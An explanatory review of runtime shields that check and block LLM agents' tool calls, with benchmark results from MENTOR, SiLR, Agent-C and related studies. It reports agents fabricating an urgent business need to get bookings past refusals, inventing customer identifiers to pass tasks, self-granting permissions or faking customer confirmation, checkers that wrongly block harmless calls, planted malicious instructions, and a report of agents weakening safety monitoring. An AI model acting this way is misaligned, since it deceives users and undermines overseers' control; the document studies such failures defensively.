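A shield that only blocks actions can prevent an agent from finishing its task. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) ran AgentSpec on a task where the user asks for a business-class flight that company rules don't allow. The agent should have booked economy instead. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. On another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly classified each one as needing the user's confirmation.

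MENTOR, the shield that Anand and colleagues propose, suggests a permitted call whenever it blocks a forbidden one. Before MENTOR is used, language models translate a written manual into formal rules about the order of calls and the values of their arguments. A program then turns the rules about order into a game, much like the one for the water tank. For each position in the game, the program marks which tools would lead to a violation and which would bring the task closer to completion.

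For example, if the manual requires a distance check before any booking and the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago, MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests check_distance for that route. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is incomplete.

MENTOR has two versions. One sends its decisions and advice as text. The other also masks the tokens of forbidden tool names and argument values and raises the probability of useful ones. Anand and colleagues tested both on AgentOrca, a benchmark of procedures in banking and healthcare. The table shows the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded.

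| Agent | Bank, no shield | Bank, text | Bank, tokens | Healthcare, no shield | Healthcare, text | Healthcare, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |

Text advice did better in all eight cases, even though the token version returns the same advice after each call. The token version used more random sampling, which may explain part of the gap. On a second benchmark, Llama 3.1 sometimes didn't follow the text advice, and the token version raised its score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Token control seems most useful for models that don't follow advice well.

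MENTOR doesn't enforce all its rules as hard constraints. A language model interprets the user's request and any free-text results, and it can misread them. On the second benchmark, the shield also let the agent finish after 25 calls even if required steps were incomplete.

### SiLR: recovering from a violation

Agent-C starts from a trace that complies with the rules. But an agent repairing a system may start with limits already exceeded, and a shield that accepts only fully safe results will then block every partial repair.

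Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this in a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. Their shield tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulator and then decides whether to apply it to the original. They compared several rules for accepting an action, using situations that could be repaired but not in one step:

| An action is acceptable if | Recovered, three situations | Recovered, 24 situations |
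|---|---|---|
| No line is overloaded afterwards | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload grows by no more than 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded, and no overloaded line gets more than about 5% worse (SiLR) | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The zeros in the first row occur because no single action could fix the chosen situations. They still show why an operator can't use the desired final state as the test for every step.

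A limit on the total overload fails for a different reason, which is that one line can get much worse while the total falls. Suppose two lines have overloads of 10 each, and an action changes them to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is almost twice as overloaded. Accepting such an action can also lead the agent into a state it doesn't recover from. SiLR rejects the action and has the agent propose another from the same state.

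SiLR's guarantee is weaker than "no line gets worse", because it allows a line's overload to grow by up to 5% at every step, or up to 48% over the eight steps of an episode. The guarantee also holds only if the simulator predicts the real grid's response exactly.

### What enforcement costs

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, measured the costs in a simulation published in October 2026. The agent organizes medical evacuations and may share casualty records only with approved facilities. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, controlled the agent in 12 episodes for each of four conditions:

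| | Forbidden state reached, no shield | Forbidden state reached, shield | Calls refused per shielded episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a planted malicious instruction | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
| Without one | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

Zero violations in only 12 episodes is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to 24%. The shield refused more calls in the harmless episodes than in the attacked ones, so a large share of its interference was in runs that would probably have broken no rule.

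A larger test replaced the language model with a simple scripted planner that doesn't take the rules into account. Without a shield, the planner delivered the record in all 400 episodes but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the shield, it broke none and delivered the record in 85%. In all 60 failed deliveries, the planner couldn't reach any approved facility, so the shield didn't prevent any delivery that the rules allowed. The shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. However, the planner's script specified how to respond to each kind of refusal, and a language model may respond less sensibly.

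The checks themselves can be fast. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor took about five microseconds per event, not counting the time the model needs to revise its plan. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a language model acted as the checker, and token use rose by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8, partly because of a separate planning step.

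### From safe actions to a safe task

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that agents complete tasks safely. The evidence comes mainly from a study by Sah and colleagues, in which a checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

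The checker did not cause this low rate. On the airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B completed no tasks safely with or without the policy-aware checker, while GLM-4-9B improved from 0.7% without it to 4.7% with it. The 94% figure is also somewhat doubtful, because an audit found that GPT-OSS-20B used invented identifiers in 93.7% of its shop episodes. In one, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search returned an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

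The gap between following the rules and completing the task exists with exact checkers too. On the airline tasks, Agent-C raised Sonnet's conformance by 30 percentage points, or 15 of 50 tasks, but the number of completed tasks rose by less than one on average. Nearly all the tasks in which it prevented a violation still failed.

Reddy and colleagues got more encouraging results with four exact checks for the airline's tools. The share of tasks completed by GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they didn't repeat that test. Blocking helped because a forbidden cancellation would itself have made the final database wrong. In one task, the user lied to obtain a cancellation. Agents without the checks handled it correctly at most once in 16 runs, while agents with them did so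 every time, because the checks relied on the database instead of what the user said.

On another task, a check repeatedly blocked the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five attempts. After a call is blocked, the agent can complete the task only if there is a permitted way to do it and the agent can find it.

### Who writes the rules?

An exact checker enforces a badly written rule just as reliably as a good one. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. Their cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but their baggage rule blocked 42 calls and was wrong about 40 of them. In a separate test with shop tools that already enforced the policy, a programming mistake caused a check to block corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

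Using randomly generated variations, Kekatos and colleagues found a subtler mistake in their own rules that their hand-written tests had missed. Two ways of sharing a record required the same permission, but the program looked up that permission under a different name for each. It therefore refused all 33 harmless attempts to open a new sharing channel.

Language models can write the rules, but their reliability varies. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules for the shop. An agent using them scored the same as one using the hand-written rules, although the model had added unnecessary checks.

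To catch errors, Anand and colleagues use one model to translate the manual into rules and another to write example traces and label them as allowed or forbidden. A program reports every disagreement between the rules and the labels, and the models revise the rules and labels. Weaker models produced less effective shields. The rules can still be wrong when they match the labels, since both models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

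### What retries teach the agent

A refusal that includes an explanation can help an honest agent correct its plan. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement they report may come from these explanations rather than the blocking itself.

The same explanation can also show an agent what false claim would get its request accepted. In Anand and colleagues' travel tasks, the booking tool rejected business-class requests with a message that they required an urgent business need. Agents without a shield then often made up such a need. MENTOR prevents this by accepting an urgent need only if the user stated it in the original request. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether the reasons given with refusals helped an attacker and found no effect, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

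Retries have a longer-lasting effect if developers train the model on the results. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SiLR's shield on, then tested it with the shield off. Before this training, the model recovered in 77.8% of episodes. After training with a reward for reducing the number of overloaded lines, it recovered in only 66.7%, which suggests that it had come to depend on the shield. With a reward that also measured how much each line improved, it recovered in 84.4%. The test covered only nine situations, so these differences are uncertain, but they fit the robotics finding that a shield should stay on after training.

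### When the agent's preferences are bad

Low distortion is no virtue if the agent's preferences among permitted actions are themselves harmful, because the conditional target keeps them.

Suppose a thief has taken over a customer's account and persuades an agent to redirect a refund. The shop allows refunds to the original card or to a gift card already in the account, which the thief can spend. The agent chooses the thief's PayPal account with probability 0.90, the gift card with probability 0.08 and the original card with probability 0.02. Reject-and-resample blocks PayPal without distorting the relative probabilities of the two allowed options, so it chooses the gift card 80% of the time. Passing the case to a human after the first violation changes the distribution completely but is much safer.

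Resampling therefore has a disadvantage when an agent's aims are bad, because each rejection gives the agent another chance to get a harmful action past a fallible checker or find one that the rules don't cover. An operator can limit retries, treat repeated violations as a warning sign or, as MENTOR does, shift probability towards useful actions. None of these is meant to preserve the model's distribution.

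### Keeping the shield out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, which shows why safety rules must be enforced by something the agent can't tamper with. SiLR's checker relies only on the simulator and never reads the model's prompt or reasoning. Zhou and colleagues altered the agent's instructions or the information it received in 60 test episodes, and none of these attacks left the grid in a worse state or produced a false report of recovery.

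A separate checker is not enough if some actions bypass it. Kekatos and colleagues found that three of their tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the check. They now test every tool that can place a record by attempting a forbidden placement and confirming that the checker blocks it.

They also found that the agent could grant itself the permission that a rule required. To prevent this, they recorded who performed each action and counted only permissions from someone else. Agent-C's tests have a similar weakness. To show that a customer has approved a change, the agent calls a tool named action_confirmed, which adds the approval to the trace. An agent that called this tool without asking the customer would satisfy the formal rule but break the policy that the rule is meant to enforce.
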